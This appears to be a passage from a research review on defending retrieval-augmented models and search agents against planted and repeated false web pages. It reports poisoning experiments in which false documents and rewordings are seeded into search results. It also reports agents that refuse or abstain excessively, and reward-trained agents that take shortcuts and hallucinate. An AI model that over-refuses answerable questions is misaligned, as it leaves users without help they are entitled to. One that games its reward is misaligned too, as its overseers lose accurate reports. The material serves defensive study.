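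One reply is that a system should require independent sources, whether or not they disagree. Fifty trials with the same result would then count as strong support, while fifty copies of a rumour would count as a single source. Suppose the blog, its near-copy and the shop all rely on one press release, while the review and the agency rely on separate trials. Choosing the page most similar to the query from each origin gives A, D and E, so two of the three pages contain the true answer. MMR left out the agency's page because it agreed with the review, but an independence rule would include it because it relies on a separate trial.

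Some systems try to check for independence. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a scheme that gives a claim extra credit only if separate chains of sources lead to it. Two chains don't count as separate if they share an original source or if AI models of the same family produced them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, the work on Yuanbao's answers, trained a small model to use its sources better, with a reward that depended partly on their independence. On 512 questions, the share of answers that cited at least two independent sources for the main claim rose from 31% to 62%, as judged by another model. The reward didn't include accuracy, so it is unclear whether the answers also became more accurate.

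The reply answers the objection in principle, but independence is hard to measure. Software misses most of the articles that journalists rework from a shared source, and AI-written pages add more rewordings. Counting sources can fail even when detection is fairly good. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, each false claim had ten copies and the software recognised 92% of copies. The chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%, and one missed copy was enough to count as a second source. Publishing more copies would raise that chance.

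A strict requirement for two independent sources would also exclude true claims. In the simulation, half of the true claims had only one origin by assumption, so the rule blocked them. A newspaper that exposes a scandal is at first the only source for it, and the first trial to show that a treatment fails has no other trial to confirm it yet. Independent support should therefore raise a system's confidence in a claim, but a lack of it shouldn't automatically keep a credible page from the model.

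Some questions call for different viewpoints. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on values, so an answer based on ten independent sources with the same opinion could still be one-sided. Zhong and colleagues score coverage of perspectives only for questions that require several perspectives or open-ended analysis. This limits false balance on factual questions if the system classifies the question correctly. Varied sources don't ensure a balanced answer, though. Jin and colleagues found that highly diverse content didn't guarantee that an answer to a debate question acknowledged the dispute.

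## Training and prompting models to doubt their sources

Reranking and diversity constraints can reduce the number of false pages a model receives, but some will still get through, and in a data void the model may receive little else. Developers can also change the model so that it doubts weak pages.

### Doubt that follows the evidence

Skepticism is useful if a model adjusts its confidence in a claim to the quality of the evidence. Good evidence should raise its confidence a lot, weak evidence a little, and a copy of a page it has already read hardly at all. In the supplement example with a cutoff of four, a usefully skeptical model would trust the medical review over the three pages that contradict it.

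A model can also appear skeptical by refusing to answer whenever its sources look doubtful, or by ignoring the pages and answering from memory. Answering from memory fails when facts have changed or when the question concerns something the training data didn't cover. Both habits stop a model from repeating false pages, so researchers can't distinguish them from good judgement using a test that contains only false pages.

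Suppose three models each read equal numbers of true and false claims. The figures are invented.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts most pages | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Doubts all pages equally | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Doubts weak pages | 85% | 20% | 81% |

The model that applies the same doubt to every page accepts half as many false claims as the trusting one, but the claims it accepts are no more likely to be true. Similarly, when Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three reports were reprints, it rejected the true claims along with the false ones.

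### A sentence of warning

The easiest way to make a model more skeptical is to add a one-sentence warning to its prompt. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models with questions about common sense, ethics and general knowledge. Without a warning, a false passage about the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by 6 points or less.

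The researchers then had three copies of a model debate each question and vote. When all three copies had read the false passage, adding a sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable significantly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points. When the passage was true or there was no passage, the same sentence changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

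The warning came close to producing useful skepticism, since it helped with false passages and did no clear harm with true ones. But each task had fewer than 200 questions, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The models could also answer many of the questions without any passage, so they could disregard the passage and rely on their training, which wouldn't work for questions about last week's news.

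Becker and colleagues also added an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the ethics questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 and 8 points. The researchers attribute this to the list coming too late, after the other agents had stated their answers.

Warnings seem to work less well against repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to judge the credibility of each answer's sources and to ignore repetition when choosing. The instruction weakened the repetition bias, but usually not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources.

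### Checking during and after the research

A longer prompt can include instructions for checking claims. Zhu and colleagues tested one on DeerFlow, one of their two open-source research agents, after planting false documents in its search results. The prompt required the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to support any claim that affected the conclusion with either a primary source or several reliable sources that didn't seem to repeat one another. If the evidence was weak, outdated or conflicting, the agent had to qualify the claim or leave it out.

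The researchers also tested a checking agent that worked on the finished report. It picked out the most important claims and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims the evidence supported, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. The table gives the range across three language models.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
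| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, however, adoption fell from 76% to 57% with the prompt alone, 58% with the checking agent alone, and 62% with both. With 100 tasks, the small difference between using both defences and using either alone could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the checking agent searched the same results as the original agent, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as support.

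The wide ranges show that the benefit depends heavily on the language model. The researchers counted only how often reports adopted false conclusions. A blank report would score perfectly on this measure, because it doesn't count how many true findings the agents removed.

### Models that know better when asked

The models that ran these agents could recognise the planted documents as misleading. Before the experiment, five language models with search tools, including the three that later ran the agents, checked every document. Zhu and colleagues revised any document that a model judged to be real, and kept only those that all five called misleading. When the three models then worked as research agents, they adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports.

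So the main problem was probably that nothing made the models stop to check a convincing paper during research, not that they lacked the ability. When they checked a document, they had only that document and one question about it, whereas during research they had a plan to follow and a report to write. Better fact-checking skills may therefore achieve little unless the system also triggers a check, for example whenever a document adds a claim that the conclusion will depend on. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking throughout the research for this reason.

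The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because the checks took place before the planted documents were in any search results. The filter also doesn't show how often the five models would have labeled a true document misleading. If they often did, running the same check on every page would also remove good evidence.

More capable models won't necessarily be more skeptical. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence raised models' belief in false claims by 93% on average. Larger models were sometimes easier to mislead, and models optimised for reasoning tended to build on the evidence instead of checking it against what they had learned in training. Some increase in belief is reasonable, though, when a model can't tell that the evidence is fabricated. A better measure would be how much more belief rises with real evidence than with fabricated evidence.

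### Training on credibility labels

Another approach is to tell the model how credible each page is and train it to use that information. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this credibility-aware generation. They put a high, medium or low credibility label in front of every document. To create the training data, they gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled documents and correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They then trained small models to produce these explanations.

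In the training data, the labels came only from a retriever's relevance scores. In the tests, they also reflected the document's age and source, according to this rule:

label = the lower of S and max(R − floor(T / limit), 1)

R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the document's age, and the age limit depends on how quickly the answer goes out of date. If a highly relevant article from a reliable source is two and a half times as old as the limit, its score is 3 − 2 = 1, so it gets a low label. A document needs to be relevant, recent and from a reliable source to get a high label.

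One test used 480 multiple-choice news questions. Three quarters of the articles for each question were fake, and all the fake articles had low labels. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| Model | No labels | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |

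Without training, the models made little use of the labels, and Llama 2 did worse than guessing because most of the articles supported wrong answers. Training more than doubled the accuracy of both Llama models. The larger ChatGPT model of the time used the labels better without training, improving from 23.1% to 40.8%. Leading models in 2026 may not need training to use such labels.

The quality of the labels matters more. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the trained 7B model answered 34.0% correctly with the retriever's labels. Its accuracy rose to 62.6% when the researchers gave high labels to exactly the passages that contained the evidence.

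A simpler way to use credibility labels is to discard every document with a low one. Pan and colleagues argue that this loses useful information whenever a label is wrong. The fairest comparison is with a Llama 2 7B model trained on the same questions without labels. After low-credibility documents were discarded, it answered 40.8% of the polluted news questions correctly, compared with 44.2% for the model trained to use labels. On questions with changing answers, the gap was much larger (64.2% compared with 82.6%). But the two models also trained on different kinds of answer, since only one learned from explanations, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

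### Reducing attention to doubtful pages

CrAM, a method by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, changes the model's internal calculations instead of its training. As a language model writes, components called attention heads give a weight to each earlier piece of text, which determines how much that piece contributes to the next word. In each head, the weights add up to 1. CrAM first rescales the pages' credibility scores:

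rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention on each page by the page's rescaled score and adjusts the weights so they add up to 1 again. The user's question always has a score of 1.

Suppose the four pages about supplement X have reliabilities of 0.5 each for the blog and its near-copy, 0.4 for the shop and 1.0 for the medical review. The rescaled scores are 0.17, 0.17, 0 and 1. If an attention head originally gave a weight of 0.2 to each page and 0.2 to the question, the change raises the review's weight to 0.43, lowers the weights of the blog and its copy to 0.07 each, and reduces the shop's to 0.

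The formula always reduces the lowest score to zero, however good the page is. If the model received only the medical review (1.0) and the health agency's page (0.95), the affected heads would give the agency's page no attention.

CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to false answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues gave the model questions along with a false document, blocked one head at a time from attending to that document, and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell. Llama 3 8B answered 36.9% of Natural Questions correctly when CrAM changed only the selected heads, compared with 22.4% when it changed all of them.

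The main test combined four good Wikipedia passages with one false article by GPT-3.5. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3 8B.

| What the model received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four good passages | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| The same, plus a false article | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| With GPT-3.5's credibility scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| After excluding passages that GPT-3.5 scored low | 26.6% | 57.7% |
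| With CrAM and GPT-3.5's scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| With CrAM and perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

A single false article roughly halved the model's accuracy, and CrAM recovered most of the loss. It beat excluding doubtful passages by 4 to 5 points with this model and by less than 3 points with the other two. With perfect credibility scores, accuracy on Natural Questions was even higher than without the false article. Deng and colleagues suggest that some false articles helped by mentioning the correct answer in order to deny it, so a false article that never mentions the correct answer would not help in this way.

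Changing the prompt sometimes works better than changing attention. Adila and colleagues used their credibility estimates in both ways. For the prompt version, they asked the model the same question several times, with scores from different embedding networks, and kept the answer most similar to the others. For both Mistral models, this did slightly better than changing attention on all four sets of short-answer questions. It also works on models whose internal calculations are inaccessible.

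Like reliability priors, credibility labels and attention methods leave the judgement to whoever supplies the scores.

### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer whether or not a source repeats itself. They used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model. One copy, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, learned to match the teacher's answers in two situations:

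loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Training makes the loss as small as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of p and the student gives it q, then, with two possible answers:

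D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term of the loss keeps the student's preferences between sources close to the teacher's. The second penalises any change in those preferences when a table appears twice. Suppose the teacher gives a government agency's answer a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% when each table appears once, but only 40% when the other source's table appears twice. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.184 = 0.147. If the student's probability falls only to 60%, the loss is 0.017.

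The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. They also prompted it to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt.

When an unsourced table appeared twice against a government agency's table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 percentage points, a reduction of 79.2%. When the repeated table came from a social media user instead, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency's table over an unsourced one (21.5 points instead of 29.6).

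The student therefore learned something general about repetition, since neither kind of source was in its training data. But it learned to copy the teacher's preferences, good or bad. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which software could have removed. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings, such as with reworded articles.

### Rewarding agents that keep searching

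Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *SOAR* (2026) points out that this reward can't distinguish an answer based on retrieved evidence from one based on memory. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) found that it also lets agents take shortcuts and hallucinate. That paper adds rewards for complete and factual evidence.

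In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how such training affects an agent's response to repeated claims. Their agents answered two sets of questions (1,114 in total) that required facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The agents could search up to four times and received three passages each time. The researchers added eight rewordings of a false claim to the collection but left the original evidence in place. In a separate test, they deleted the evidence, so the right response was to abstain. All rows in the table use Qwen2.5-7B.

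| Agent | Correct answers that switched to the false claim | Searches that found the original evidence despite the false claims | Abstained when the evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| With a defensive prompt | 61.0% | 7.9% | 52.7% |
| Trained with the usual reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| Trained with EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |

The usual training made the agent more likely to adopt the false claim and almost eliminated abstention. The defensive prompt didn't help. In a separate analysis, three agents switched to the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they had found the original evidence, and in 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Questions with easy-to-find evidence may also be easier to answer, but the gap is large. The copies seem to have misled the agents mainly by filling the search results and leading them to stop searching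 early. A skeptical agent therefore has to keep searching as well as weigh the pages it already has.

EchoSpec changes the reward. The agent gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining when an answer exists, and −λ for a wrong answer. If its answer is correct with probability p, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is better than abstaining when:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The usual reward has λ = 0, so any guess is at least as good as abstaining. With λ = 1, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 4, more than 80%.

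This rule works only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of being right. In the earlier calculation for supplement X, mistaking three pages based on one press release for independent sources lowered the probability of the right answer from 89% to 60%. With λ = 4, that mistake would make an agent abstain when it should answer. So repetition bias can cause unnecessary refusals as well as false answers.

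Yang and colleagues set λ to just 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9%. But when the agent hadn't found the original evidence, they gave only a quarter of the usual reward for a correct answer, which raised the threshold to 29%.

With the new reward alone, the trained agent still switched to the false claim 69.4% of the time. Before training, the agent hardly ever searched past the copies, so there was little good behaviour to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate successful searches by a larger model that had received hints about the relevant articles. Imitation alone reduced the rate to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 28.9%.

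Some of the improvement depended on which model wrote the false claims. The rate was 19.0% for claims by the model that had written the training examples, but 38.8% for claims by a different model. Removing clusters of similar passages reduced the untrained agent's rate to 22.8%. Combining this filter with EchoSpec brought the rate down to 12.8%, which suggests that training and deduplication can complement each other.

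### The costs of too much doubt

Models that doubt their sources can easily end up refusing to answer. Yang and colleagues also tested a method in which several agents debate the retrieved documents. It adopted a single false claim in only 7.4% of cases, but it abstained on 76% of questions even when the collection contained no false claims.

Training details can also make an agent abstain too often. Reinforcement learning often divides the differences between rewards by their spread. If an agent abstains in three attempts and answers wrongly in three others, this division cancels the penalty λ, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. In one run with λ = 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions that had an answer. EchoSpec leaves out the division.

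With that change, EchoSpec answered about 74% of the questions in seven standard sets. It was right on 47.1% of those it answered, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, an agent trained with the usual reward that almost never abstained. But EchoSpec got only 34.9% of all the questions right. Search-R1 had correctly answered 22% of the questions that EchoSpec refused.

These refusals depended only loosely on whether the evidence was available. The Qwen version of EchoSpec abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available. A version based on Llama 3.1 did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%. Some refusals were reasonable even when the evidence was available, because the agent might not have found it.

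Too much doubt can also stop a model from updating outdated beliefs. Yang and colleagues also edited the original passage to give a different answer, as a real page might change when the facts do. On one of the two test sets, EchoSpec's accuracy fell from 25.9% on the original passages to 13.5% on the edited ones, while AutoRefine, an agent that never abstained, fell from 32.1% to 20.1%. EchoSpec sometimes abstained when the new text conflicted with the model's existing beliefs. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, phi4 and two Gemini models rejected most legitimate updates even without special training.

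Agents that resist repeated false claims also benefit less from repeated true ones. The researchers reran the test with eight copies of a true claim, changing only the answer in the text. These are the shares of correct answers on the same test set.

| Agent | No copies | Eight copies of a true claim | Eight copies of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 16.6% | 51.7% | 4.3% |
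| Search-R1 | 24.1% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| EchoSpec | 25.9% | 44.2% | 17.9% |

An agent can't avoid this loss by reading the copies more carefully, because the true and false ones look the same. Which agent gives more correct answers therefore depends on how often repeated claims are true. By these figures, Search-R1 gives more if over about 40% of them are true, or about 50% on the other test set. This comparison counts abstaining as no better than a wrong answer, so it understates the case for EchoSpec where mistakes are dangerous. For everyday facts, where most repeated claims are probably true, Search-R1 might well give more correct answers.

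None of these tests measured what happens to true, surprising claims found only in a weak source, such as a patient forum that reports a drug's side effect before any journal does. Planting true findings alongside the false ones would show how many of the true ones Zhu and colleagues' defences remove.
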